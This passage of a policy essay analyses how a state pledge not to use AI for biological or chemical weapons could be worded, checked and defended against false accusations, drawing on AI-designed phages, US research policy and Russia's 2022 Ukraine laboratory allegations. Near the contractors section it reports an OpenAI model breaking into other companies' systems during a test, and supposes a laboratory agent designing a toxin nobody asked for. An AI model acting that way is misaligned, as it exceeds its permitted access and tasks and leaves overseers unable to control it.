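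The InterAcademy Partnership says The Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists succeeded partly because the OPCW supported them, and it wants the BWC's members and small support unit to back the Tianjin text in the same way. The scientists who took part in a trial run of a BWC advisory body in Trieste in 2024 thought that AI protein design had "immediate relevance" to the convention. They also suggested that such a body consider codes of conduct for AI, according to the Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*. If BWC members set up such a body, the protein designers' commitments would be an obvious text for it to consider.

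### What a state pledge could use

Someone drafting a state pledge could borrow the promise about DNA almost word for word. Pledge B could add: "Our laboratories will buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and will keep records of any DNA that they make themselves." Auditors could then compare invoices and production records, though these wouldn't show what a design was for. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (Brackmann, Reiners and colleagues, 2026), a review written largely at Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss state laboratory, already cites the 2024 statement. A state pledge would need to cover more tools than the statement does, however, because "protein design" leaves out AI-written virus genomes.

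The signatories could also be useful allies. A little-noticed line of the statement commits them as individuals to "adhere to commitments on responsible AI development enacted by our respective governments". If a president issued pledge B, signatories in that country would arguably have already promised to keep it. Some work close to secret programmes. Three gave their addresses as Los Alamos, Argonne and Pacific Northwest, all laboratories of the US Energy Department. Leitenberg found the department's biodefence work missing from the American returns under the BWC. The signatures don't bind the laboratories, but a scientist there who refused an assignment could point to a public promise.

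Reporting a colleague or an employer is much harder. In a classified laboratory, the "appropriate authorities" are likely to be the officials who approved the work, and telling a journalist or a foreign inspector could lead to prison. Vladimir Pasechnik could tell Western governments about the Soviet programme only by defecting. Many of his colleagues knew less than he did because they worked under the programme's civilian cover. They could have signed a statement like the 2024 one in good faith, and colleagues who knew the programme's real purpose could have signed it to protect the cover. A developer of AI tools may know even less, since someone can train a general protein model without ever learning which other department uses it.

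Pledge B could make reporting safer by adding this sentence: "Anyone who reports a suspected breach in good faith to the responsible committee of parliament will be protected from punishment." The committee's members would need security clearance and access to the laboratories. Otherwise, they would have to rely on the ministry to tell them whether a complaint was true. An honest government would risk some leaks and mistaken accusations, but the risk would be greater for a government with a secret programme if its scientists believed the protection was real.

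## AI-designed viruses and the choice of which tools a pledge covers

The protein designers' commitments of 2024 deal with single molecules. Eighteen months later, on 17 September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in Palo Alto, California, posted a paper describing 16 whole, working viruses with complete genomes written by AI. All 16 infect only bacteria. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* noted at the time that the paper had not yet been peer-reviewed.

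James Lewis, in the CEPA article that describes a leaders' commitment on AI and biological weapons, dates the first AI-designed viruses to August 2026. He is referring to the same work, which King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) published in its reviewed version, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, in *Science* on 6 August. A week later, Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* described the paper as "already old". So the calls for an international agreement that Lewis mentions came nearly a year after the result became public.

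### What the team made

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. Doctors can use phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure, but bacteria become resistant to phages too. The team wanted to know whether AI could design a wide enough variety of phages to keep up with the bacteria.

The scientists used two versions of Evo, a genome language model, which learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Their template was a phage that has only 11 genes and that biologists have studied for almost a century. Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times that Evo generated 700,000 genomes. The scientists made DNA for the 285 that looked most promising, and 16 of these produced viable viruses. A mixture containing the new phages overcame two strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to the template. King and colleagues found that a similar mixture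 of natural phages did not overcome them.

Simon Jackson, who studies phage therapy at Waikato University, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that half of the working phages designed with Evo had picked up mutations, so evolution had probably improved the designs. The new viruses closely resemble known ones. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona, thought the risk was lower than with ordinary language models because scientists must test the designs one by one and most fail.

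That is more reassuring about a lone attacker than about a government, which can pay for hundreds of tests. But longer genomes would strain even a government's laboratories. CAS, the American Chemical Society's information service, expects that as genomes get longer, the number of designs scientists must build and test will rise much faster than the computing cost. The phage study does not show that AI can write a virus dangerous to people.

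The team also took precautions by leaving viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants or fungi out of Evo's training data and by working with a harmless strain of bacteria. Earlier tests had shown that this omission kept Evo 2, the newer version, from designing human viruses. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Zimmer that this was commendable, because developers "don't get any guidance from anywhere on what they should be doing".

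A government with a weapons programme would not have to be so careful. Evo 2 is openly available, and someone with the right skills could train such a model further on data its developers left out. Hanke and his colleague Thomas Inglesby wrote in *Science*, as quoted by Common Dreams, that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not".

A pledge about state programmes would be a small part of governing AI models like Evo. Evo may help doctors treat infections, but a similar model trained differently might help someone cause them. The pledge's drafter would have to decide whether to identify forbidden work by the kind of tool, the computation or data used to build it, what people do with it, or why they do it.

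### Naming the tool

INHR's recommendations to governments include a glossary with two definitions that a pledge's drafters could copy. A biological AI model is trained on biological data for tasks in the life sciences. A general-purpose model is trained on a large amount of broad data and can perform a wide range of tasks. Evo is a biological model, and ChatGPT is a general-purpose one.

These definitions are easy to apply, but they don't separate dangerous tools from harmless ones. INHR's examples of biological data include records of epidemics, so a program that forecasts how many hospital beds a city will need in a flu season is also a biological AI model. A pledge to keep such models out of defence laboratories would therefore stop a lot of useful work. It would also not cover the software that proposed toxic molecules in the 2022 demonstration, because a chemistry model learns from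 chemical data and usually does only one kind of task. INHR wrote the definitions only for its own recommendations, so this omission isn't an error, but a pledge covering chemical weapons would need a third definition.

Several groups have tried to sort biological tools more finely, by risk. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* builds on an earlier index by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The two organizations rated 57 advanced tools and placed 13 in the high-concern "Red" category. One reason for concern was that some tools can predict mutations.

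In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, sorts tools by what they contribute. It concentrates on tools that help design or engineer something biological, plan experiments or create further tools, and gives less attention to those that only classify, interpret or check the quality of data.

Ratings like these would help a company decide which customers to check. They are less suited to a state pledge. Vaccine developers also want to predict mutations, so a government that promised to avoid every "Red" tool would give up some of its defences. A tool with a low rating could also still contribute to a weapons programme, for example if a weapons factory used an ordinary language model to schedule its shifts.

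A government could still use the ratings for disclosure, by announcing which of the riskiest tools its defence laboratories use and for what purpose. This would be difficult at present because the index does not name the tools it assessed, according to the *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, an unsigned paper on how governments regulate such tools. Withholding the names avoids advertising the most dangerous tools, but it leaves governments without a public list to report against.

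### Counting computation or limiting data

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report an AI model to the government if its training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because these models are usually much smaller. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

*AI and biosecurity* (2024) similarly proposed regulating biological models, beginning with those that combined very large amounts of computation, such as the order's 10²⁶ operations, with very large amounts of biological data. The regulation would also cover smaller models trained on especially sensitive data that few people can obtain, such as new findings about what lets a virus spread widely.

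The phage study suggests that the higher threshold is poorly suited to biological models. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation by multiplying a model's parameters by its units of training data, and then by six. The team used versions of Evo with 7 billion parameters. If one of these was trained on all nine trillion DNA letters that Zimmer reports for Evo, its training took about 4 × 10²³ operations, which is above the biological threshold but less than a hundredth of the general one. Evo 1, the older version, was trained on far less data and probably fell below both thresholds.

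A computation threshold also becomes outdated quickly, because developers learn to get the same performance from less computation. And if a president pledged not to design biological weapons with models above a certain size, the pledge would seem to leave the army free to use smaller ones. The 2023 order avoided this problem because it only required companies to report their models.

Other scientists would rather control the data. In February 2026 more than 100 researchers argued in *Science* that governments should limit access to a narrow band of new, sensitive pathogen data and leave most biological data open. They compared this with existing rules that protect patients' records, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). One of them, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, said legitimate researchers should have access but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

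Pannu also acknowledged that experts have not yet produced a framework for identifying the dangerous data. Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American that nobody knows whether a model needs data about a particular virus to reproduce it or could work it out from data about other viruses. If other viruses are enough, withholding a narrow set of data would achieve much less.

A more basic objection, for a state pledge, is that the proposal would leave a state weapons programme with about as much data as before. Governments would run the access system and would presumably give access to their own defence laboratories, some of which produce the data. The proposal is still a sensible way to keep sensitive data from terrorists and careless developers.

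### Naming the activity

A third option is to leave the software unspecified and list the kinds of work that the state will not use AI for: designing an agent, planning how to make it, producing it, and developing a way to deliver it. This works better with new technology, because the pledge covers toxin design whichever program the laboratory uses.

The Belfer Center at Harvard attributes the risk to the combination of advanced AI models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing, each of which is useful on its own. It considers the immediate danger to be that language models make existing methods easier to follow, and AI-assisted pathogen design to be the more serious danger in the long term. A pledge would need to cover both language models and design tools to address both dangers.

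The United States Government (2026) drew a roughly similar line in its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July. The policy bars federal funding for research with a biological agent if the research has, or is likely to have, one of seven outcomes and could also do significant harm to society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it resist vaccines or treatment, and changing which hosts it can infect. Earlier American rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, and Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) calls the move away from lists a significant change. The general purpose criterion in the two weapons conventions also avoids lists.

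A ban based on outcomes alone would cover too much research. The AI-designed phages could infect bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage, which arguably counts as a change in the hosts they infect. The ban would not apply to this work because it poses no serious harm to society, but someone has to make that judgment, and it is much harder for a virus that has never existed. Hanke raised this difficulty with Zimmer, asking, "What is the risk of what I've never seen before?"

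The policy also does not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new agents, "unless it involves an entity of concern". It does apply when researchers plan to make or modify an agent that they designed computationally. The policy defines entities of concern as certain foreign countries, institutions and individuals, although Zimmer's article mistakenly describes them as dangerous organisms such as smallpox. An American university could therefore use federal money to design a more dangerous pathogen on a computer without breaking the policy, provided it had no such foreign partner and did not plan to make the pathogen.

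Pledge B would cover research and design, which the American policy does not. But its list of activities leaves out planning an attack and carrying one out. A military staff that used AI to choose targets for an existing biological weapon would break pledge A, which mentions use, and the BWC as its members understand it, but might not break pledge B. The drafter should add "planning or use" to the list.

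### Naming the purpose

None of these lists of activities is enough on its own to define what a pledge forbids, because vaccine developers also design, test and produce. Pledge B therefore forbids the activities only when they serve biological or chemical weapons. The phage team would comply with this rule, since it wanted to treat infections, chose a harmless virus and published its results.

This follows the two conventions, so a government could apply the same test to a toxin and to the software used to design it. It also makes a precise definition of AI less important, because designing a weapon with ordinary statistics would still violate the BWC.

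As in biodefence, the weakness is that outsiders can see the work more easily than the reason for it. AI makes this somewhat worse. A general model has no purpose until someone gives it a task, so an inspector who found one on a ministry's computers would learn almost nothing about its intended use. A state can also reuse a saved design for a new purpose without changing it. A toxin designed for a detector test one year could become the start of a weapon the next, if a new minister wanted one.

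Even so, purpose has to be the deciding test, because each of the others either bans ordinary medical research or permits weapons work done with software it doesn't cover. The list of activities is still worth including, so that laboratory directors know computer design counts. Types of tool, amounts of computation and sensitive data are better left to disclosure rules, where a poor definition would create some unnecessary paperwork for a government but would not make any weapons work look permissible.

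### Six activities under pledge B

The verdicts below assume that each user is telling the truth about the purpose.

| Work done with AI | Under pledge B | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A language model summarises open literature on toxins for an office that is looking for a weapon | Covered | This is weapons research, even if every paper is public |
| A model predicts how a virus will escape immunity, for a vaccine | Exempt | A vaccine is not a weapon |
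| A design tool proposes a variant of a toxin to test a detector | Unclear | The purpose is defensive, but the result may be a new toxin |
| A model forecasts how an aerosol will spread, for civil defence | Exempt | The purpose is to protect people |
| A chemistry model improves a legal pesticide | Exempt | The CWC permits farming uses |
| An AI agent runs a contractor's laboratory | Unclear | The answer depends on each job, and perhaps on what several jobs add up to |

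Pledge B clearly forbids only the literature summary, which looks the most innocent of the six. It would exempt the summary if the same office wanted it to find out what a foreign army might possess. An outsider who saw only the request and the answer could not tell which purpose the office had. A government could reduce suspicion by giving such work to its defensive laboratories and keeping it away from offices that buy or develop weapons.

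Pledge B allows predicting immune escape, even though it sounds alarming. The aim is to speed up vaccine research, despite the new risks of misuse that Shakhnovich and Esvelt see in protein language models. Making the virus to check a prediction would be a separate matter. In the United States, that could fall under the July policy, which lets funders weigh an experiment's value for developing vaccines and treatments against its potential harm.

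The toxin variant is difficult because a design file has no quantity that could be evidence of its purpose. The laboratory could help its case by writing down, before it starts, which detector it wants to test and why known toxins are unsuitable, and by deleting the design afterwards. It could also test the detector with a harmless protein that resembles the toxin, if that would answer the same question.

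Forecasts of aerosol spread help emergency services decide which streets to evacuate after an accident or an attack. An attacker might want a similar forecast, which is another reason for pledge B to mention planning and use. As written, the pledge would rightly exempt civil defence work, but it might also fail to cover a military staff that used the same forecasting model to plan an attack.

German chemists looking for insecticides in the 1930s discovered the first nerve agents, and the army took over the result. A company that uses a chemistry model to search for better pesticides, and discards the candidates that are too poisonous to people, breaks none of the sample pledges. If it passed those candidates to a defence ministry that wanted a weapon, the ministry would be using AI in weapons research, even though the company ran the model for farmers. In most countries, pledge B would not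 otherwise cover the company, because it binds only the state and its contractors.

AI agents are the newest and hardest case, because they can complete a long series of steps with little supervision. The Frontier Model Forum pays particular attention to agents' use of biological tools. INHR wants governments and developers to test connected systems of models, robots and tools, because testing each model separately may miss what the components can do together.

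A ministry could send a contractor's agent ten small jobs, none of which looked like weapons research, and assemble the results itself. The contractor could then truthfully say it knew of no forbidden purpose. Pledge B would still cover the ministry, because the pledge depends on the ministry's purpose, but the contractor's staff would have nothing to report.

An AI agent might also do something that nobody asked for. Common Dreams mentions an OpenAI model that broke into other companies' systems during a test in the summer of 2026. If an agent in a state laboratory designed a toxin while pursuing a permitted goal, the government could argue that it never intended this and so had kept its pledge. That might be true, but it would also be a convenient excuse. A better pledge would make the official who set the task responsible for stopping and reporting such work, and would require the laboratory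 to keep the agent's records.

### Contractors, allies and other people's models

Pledge B covers any "contractor of our state". The term should include a company that runs a design tool for the defence ministry, but it is less clear whether the term also covers that company's subcontractors or a university working under a research grant. The wording "anyone whom our state pays or directs to do the work" would be harder to evade.

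The American policy of July 2026 shows how a government could enforce such a rule. Researchers who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their work meets the policy's definition of dangerous. An official at their institution certifies the application under penalty of law, and a review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A researcher who fails to report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The main gap is that the United States Government only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. This would matter less for a pledge about state programmes, since a government funds its own contractors.

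A more tempting way round the pledge is to let an ally do the design work with AI and then receive the results. The conventions already forbid members to help anyone make these weapons, but pledge B covers only "use" by the state's own bodies. It should also rule out commissioning or accepting such work from others, or helping them with it. The American policy attaches its conditions to funding, so they apply to work the government funds abroad as well as at home. A pledge could do the same, though those conditions would not cover work that an ally funded itself.

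A ministry can also buy access to a company's model without possessing a copy. The word "use" probably covers this. Purchased access can help outsiders check a pledge, because the company may keep records of what the ministry asked, and an honest government could let the company confirm those records to an auditor. The company might also refuse a request or close the account. A ministry with something to hide would run a model on its own computers to avoid leaving such records or being cut off.

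Open-weight models make that easy. Arc released Evo 2 with the code and technical information that other researchers need to use and develop it. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* argues that control becomes harder once such a tool has spread widely. The limits on release that INHR wants governments to consider could slow a poorer state or a terrorist group in future, but they would not affect copies people already have.

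A pledge not to possess such models would be pointless, because nearly any government can download one within hours and many of its universities will already have done so for good reasons. The pledge has to apply to what the state does with a model, and it should say that altering someone else's model counts as use. Pledge B could add: "Use includes buying access to a model, running or altering one that others have published, and paying or helping anyone else to do this work."

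The added sentence would remove several excuses but would not help anyone detect a breach on a ministry's own computers.

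## Russia's accusations over laboratories in Ukraine

If nobody can detect a breach on a ministry's own computers, a ministry that keeps its pledge will struggle to prove it. The United States and Ukraine faced a similar problem in 2022, when Russia accused them of violating the Biological Weapons Convention in Ukrainian laboratories. No other government fully endorsed the accusation, but Russia could keep repeating it because nobody had the authority to investigate and settle the matter.

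### What the laboratories did

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left weapons sites and weapons scientists scattered across 15 countries. That year the United States started the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme to secure the sites and to give the scientists a reason not to sell their skills abroad. The programme began with nuclear weapons and later expanded to biological laboratories. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention confronting false allegations and disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes an August 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry to stop the spread of pathogens and expertise that someone could use to develop biological weapons.

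The Pentagon funded the programme through its Defense Threat Reduction Agency, whose staff had built the secret germ factory in Nevada a few years earlier. The money paid for buildings, equipment and studies of disease in Ukraine. The programme aimed to make deadly outbreaks, natural or man-made, less likely, according to Lederer (2022), a reporter at the United Nations. The projects that Russia later listed as suspicious mostly fit this description. In one, researchers looked for tick-borne infections in north-western Ukraine. In another, a contractor set up a system for monitoring cases of anthrax and tularaemia, which people can catch from animals.

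Russia had been making accusations about laboratories of this kind for years. Zanders thinks the campaign probably began in Georgia in 2008, and it grew after an American-funded laboratory opened near Tbilisi in 2011. By 2013 articles making similar accusations about Ukraine were appearing online. Georgia and Germany reported to BWC members in 2018 on a peer visit to the Georgian laboratory, but the Russian accusations continued. In November 2021 Russia and China complained at a BWC meeting about military biomedical work by the United States and its allies, "especially in countries near to us", according to *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022).

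### What Russia alleged

On 6 March 2022, ten days after invading Ukraine, Russia said it had found signs of an "emergency clean-up" of a military biological programme financed by the Pentagon. Ukraine had an innocent reason to destroy samples. The World Health Organization told Reuters that month that it had advised the health ministry to destroy dangerous pathogens to prevent them from escaping. On 8 March Victoria Nuland, a senior State Department official, told a Senate committee that Ukraine had biological research facilities and that she was worried Russian forces might seize them. Russian officials treated her testimony almost as an admission that the military programme existed.

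Russia also published documents that it described as classified and captured from Ukrainian laboratories. Zanders found that many of them had been on public websites for years, including the website of the US embassy in Kyiv.

Russia made a more careful argument to BWC members. The Russian Federation's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) focuses on the 2005 agreement, under which the United States could ask for samples of dangerous strains collected in Ukraine. The Pentagon could also restrict the results of the work, and Ukraine then had to withdraw them from public sources. Ukraine's health ministry had signed the agreement, but a plan registered in 2018 provided American money for 30 defence ministry facilities.

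These are reasonable things to ask about, even if they have ordinary explanations. Armies run their own health services, and reports on a laboratory's security weaknesses should not be published. Russia first argued that the agreement would create the legal conditions for a violation if the Americans selected strains for being unusually harmful. But by the end of the same paper, it was claiming that its documents confirmed research "carried out in violation" of the convention.

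One of Russia's exhibits, a 2015 memo from the Kherson branch of Ukraine's security service, arguably helps Ukraine's case. If the memo is genuine, officers there disliked the Pentagon's influence over Ukrainian laboratories, but they also warned that someone might use data from the laboratories' projects to accuse Ukraine of developing biological weapons.

### The consultations in Geneva

Under Article V of the BWC, members commit to consult one another about any problem with the convention. Russia sent the United States a diplomatic note on 13 June 2022 and found the reply inadequate, so on 29 June it asked for a formal consultative meeting. Members had held only one before, in 1997, which reached no conclusion about Cuba's accusation that the United States had spread insects to attack its crops.

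The 2022 meeting opened with a short procedural session on 26 August and resumed from 5 to 9 September. Delegates from 89 member states attended, fewer than half of the membership. They met in private and kept no summary records, according to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022). But governments could publish their own papers, and Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, counts more than 70.

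Russia focused on four subjects: an American patent that it thought had uses in biological warfare, the strains in Ukrainian laboratories, a Turkish drone equipped to spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, and the Pentagon's funding. Russia had also relied on a patent the year before, when it accused the United States of working on incapacitating chemicals, and the new patent was no better as evidence. A drone with a sprayer could spread pesticide. Neither the patent nor the drone shows that anyone in Ukraine had a biological weapon.

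Russia had a better argument about strains. It claimed that the laboratories' collections had little to do with the diseases common in Ukraine, and it submitted a paper on the country's actual health problems, *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022). This is the right kind of argument under the general purpose criterion, but laboratories also need samples of rare diseases, or their staff may not recognise one when it appears. Ukraine had already explained its work on highly contagious pathogens in papers for earlier BWC meetings.

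The United States and Ukraine answered with statements and technical briefings. State Department spokesman Ned Price claimed afterwards that the American delegation had "dispelled Russia's spurious allegations" (Price (2022), in *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention*). Lentzos read the available statements and found that 42 other states had rejected the allegations. Twelve supported the consultation process without taking a side, and 25 expressed no public view. Eight, including China, indicated that the United States and Ukraine still had questions to answer, but did not allege a violation.

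Despite this, the delegates recorded that they had reached no consensus on the outcome. Consensus required the agreement of both Russia and the United States, so Russia could prevent the meeting from clearing the countries it had accused, and the United States could have blocked a finding against itself.

### The vote in New York

On 24 October Russia complained to the UN Security Council under Article VI, which no member had invoked before, according to UNODA. A complaint under this article must include all possible evidence, and members must cooperate if the Council decides to investigate. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) recounts Russia's argument that the United States and Ukraine had still not given the "necessary explanations". Russia attached a 310-page dossier, which Lentzos found contained the same information it had given BWC members in Geneva.

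Russia's draft resolution would have created a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate and report by 30 November. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten elected members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour and no veto, so this one would have failed even if the three Western powers had abstained.

The abstaining governments had different objections, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022). Mexico thought it unrealistic to expect a commission to report in 28 days. Norway objected that Russia had made the complaint and then written the terms of the inquiry. Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case" before any investigation, meaning enough evidence to call for an answer. The United Arab Emirates was reluctant to set a precedent without broad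 agreement on how to use the article. India and Brazil wanted a binding verification system. China, which voted in favour, argued that Russia's questions in Geneva had gone unanswered and that a fair investigation could resolve them.

The failed complaint still did some damage to the BWC review conference, which began later that month. Russia blocked any mention in the final document of the Geneva meeting or the Council's vote. According to Zanders, members therefore produced no formal review of how the convention was working and barely agreed on what to do before the next conference.

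### Why nobody could settle it

The BWC has no inspectors. UN officials told the Security Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but also that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate, so their statement is weak evidence that no programme existed. The Secretary-General can send experts when a state is accused of using biological weapons, but Russia's complaint was mainly about developing them. Some of the laboratories were under Russian occupation, so even a neutral team would have had to rely partly on samples and papers that Russia had already handled.

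The laboratories did keep dangerous pathogens, and a foreign defence ministry did pay for some of the work, so Ukraine could not answer with a short denial. It had to admit most of the facts and then explain why the work was innocent, which depended on Ukraine's intentions.

Better reporting by the United States might have eased suspicion a little. It had described its projects abroad in its reports on peaceful cooperation under Article X, but in February 2022 Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin jointly called on it to report its military biological activities overseas "properly". Disclosures in 2001 had shown that the United States left whole agencies out of its earlier biodefence reports, so a government that already distrusted it had some reason to wonder what else was missing.

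However, more openness would probably not have satisfied Russia. Zanders points out that Russia kept raising new allegations, so the United States and Ukraine could never finish answering them.

### When the United States was the accuser

The United States has made accusations that turned out to be false or that outsiders still can't confirm. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins as weapons in South-East Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described a "yellow rain" that made people ill, and an American laboratory had found the toxins on plant material from Cambodia.

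Matthew Meselson, who had advised Kissinger in 1969, and several colleagues found that the yellow spots were largely pollen that honeybees had eaten and excreted in flight. British and American government laboratories tested many more samples and failed to confirm the toxins. A UN team could neither prove nor dismiss the accusation. Most outside scientists who have studied the spots accept the bee explanation, but the United States has never withdrawn the accusation, and some survivors still believe they were attacked.

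In August 1998, the United States attacked the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum after the bombing of two US embassies in East Africa. US officials said that soil from near the plant contained an ingredient for nerve gas. Sudan, which had not yet joined the CWC, asked the Security Council for an investigation, but the United States opposed one. Tests commissioned by the plant's owner found no trace of the chemical. In 1999 the US government released the owner's frozen assets instead of defending its case in court, but it did not retract the claim.

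In February 2003 Colin Powell, then secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons factories mounted on trucks. The main source was an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had not questioned themselves. In early March UN inspectors working in Iraq told the Council they had found no evidence of mobile weapons factories. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. An American-led team later concluded that two suspicious trailers found after the invasion were almost certainly for making hydrogen, and in 2011 Curveball admitted he had invented his story.

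Inspectors can therefore only partly resolve such accusations. If they find nothing, a government that already believes the accusation may conclude that the weapons are well hidden.

### The American report on compliance

The US State Department assesses every year whether other countries are keeping their arms control commitments. In its April 2025 report, which covers 2024, it raised concerns about four BWC members, with differing degrees of confidence (US State Department, 2025).

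| State | US finding | Yearly returns, by the US account | The state's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and is violating the BWC | "Nothing new to declare" on biodefence; military sites left out | Says that it and the Soviet Union did only defensive research |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and is violating the BWC | One, in 1990, with nothing to report | Denies having biological weapons |
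| China | Some past research raises concerns; no proof that it eliminated an old programme | Every year since 1989, without the old programme or research on marine toxins | Says that it complies and never had an active programme |
| Iran | Still intends to research and develop agents for offensive purposes | Two since 2011, both incomplete | Denies seeking the weapons; has reported some defensive studies |

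China's denial appears in a country-by-country survey by the Arms Control Association. North Korea issued its own denial in 2015, after an outside analyst suggested that a pesticide institute in Pyongyang could produce anthrax, and invited the entire US Congress to visit and see for itself.

The case against Russia is the most persuasive, because Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet programme and foreign inspectors never got into the military institutes. NTI notes that satellite images in 2024 also showed a major expansion at one of them, Sergiev Posad-6. But the images can't show what scientists do inside, and the State Department gives outsiders little they can check. FAS's *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an edition of the compliance report from Trump's first term for a similar lack of evidence.

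Part of the State Department's finding on Iran is its belief that the country could turn legitimate health and biodefence research into weapons production if its leaders asked. The department doesn't know whether they have told anyone to keep that option open, and it acknowledges having difficulty telling Iran's permitted work from work that the convention would ban. American officials complained that Russia drew sinister conclusions from public health research in Ukraine, and they did something similar with Iran, though with more cause for suspicion.

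In 2005 the department's list named Cuba and Syria along with the same four countries, according to the Arms Control Association, but the 2025 edition has no biological weapons finding on either. The change doesn't show whether Cuba and Syria stopped the suspected activity or the earlier evidence was poor.

The 2025 report also may contain the closest thing yet to an official accusation about AI and biological weapons. The State Department judged that China "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI tools to advance work with weapons applications. The same could be said of most countries that train biologists. A day later, The Washington Times (2025) reported that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort" and gave the State Department as its source. The department's section on biological weapons does not make that claim. The newspaper presented a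 judgment about China's capability as a report of its actions, without any new evidence.

### What a pledge about AI would add

If China had made pledge B, many readers of that newspaper article would have concluded that it had broken the pledge. A rival could easily make the same accusation against almost any government. Armed forces employ biologists and increasingly use AI, so the rival would only have to claim that the biologists were using AI to develop a weapon.

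A rival could also forge the evidence. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that letters about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were fakes, because names and dates in them were wrong. A forged transcript of a conversation between a defence scientist and a language model would give investigators less to examine, because it needs no letterhead or signature. Anyone could write a convincing one using another language model.

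A rival government would dismiss the accused government's computer records as edited. Confirmation from the model's supplier might persuade neutral governments, but Russia is unlikely to believe OpenAI's assurances about the Pentagon, and the United States would be just as sceptical of a Chinese company that vouched for the Chinese army. Visitors to the laboratory near Tbilisi could at least look at the building and talk to the staff, but they would learn very little from visiting a computing centre.

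How much a pledge would expose a state to such accusations depends on its wording. Under pledge A, an accuser would have to allege the same thing as under the treaties, so the pledge would mainly make for a better headline. Pledge B would make accusations easier because it covers research and design, so an alleged design file would be enough. The minister responsible for pledge B would have to address the accusation in parliament, which would be unpleasant but would let the government answer in public.

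Pledge C would leave a government most open to accusation, because any defensive design project missing from its yearly list would be a breach, whatever its purpose. The State Department already faults China for leaving marine toxin research out of its returns. But an honest government could also defend itself with a list it had published before the accusation. One of the best replies to Russia in 2022 was that the documents it presented as secret had been public for years, though their publication had also helped Russia, which built much of its case from them.

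### A procedure for answering

Refusing to make a pledge would not protect a government from accusations. Russia's accusations against the United States did not depend on a pledge about AI, and Russia continued to accuse Georgia after the peer visit to the laboratory there. A rival could also treat a refusal as suspicious. A pledge therefore adds some risk, but probably only a modest amount for a country that already has determined adversaries. The added risk may be larger for a small country that has not been accused before.

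A pledge could also include a procedure for accused states to reply. The Geneva meeting did not change Russia's position, but it let dozens of governments hear both sides, and none of the Council's ten elected members later voted for Russia's proposed inquiry. A realistic aim for such a procedure is to persuade governments that have not taken sides, rather than the accuser.

Pledge B has no such procedure. One based on the objections that governments raised in 2022 could read: "Any state that has made the same pledge may ask us in writing about a specific activity, and must attach its evidence. We will answer within thirty days and publish the question and our answer, leaving out only what would endanger security. If the answer does not settle the matter, we will admit experts chosen by the UN Secretary-General."

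Asking for evidence at the start would meet Ghana's objection, and letting the Secretary-General choose the experts would meet Norway's. He already keeps a list of specialists for investigating alleged attacks, although he would need governments' support to use it for this. The thirty-day deadline applies only to the written answer, so the experts could take longer than Russia's proposed commission. A limit of one open question per state would make it harder for an accuser to keep adding charges, as Russia did.

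If only states that have made the same pledge can use the procedure, an accuser has to accept questions too. Under such a rule, Russia could not have demanded answers about Ukraine without expecting questions about Sergiev Posad. This would discourage frivolous complaints, but it would also shut out governments that had honest concerns but had not made the pledge. States can also use reciprocity to stall, as Russian negotiators did when they obstructed visits in the 1990s. An accuser that disliked the rules could ignore the procedure and go straight to the press.

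The experts would also need records of the ministry's AI work, which the ministry would have to start keeping before anyone accused it.

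## The US plan to verify the Biological Weapons Convention with AI

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would take the lead in getting countries to comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. It would do this by developing "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (Trump (2025), *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, published by the US government). Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether states are keeping a treaty.

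Trump's system would look for biological weapons programmes whether or not they used AI. If it worked, it would also be the obvious way to check a pledge not to use AI to develop such weapons.

### What Trump and his officials have said

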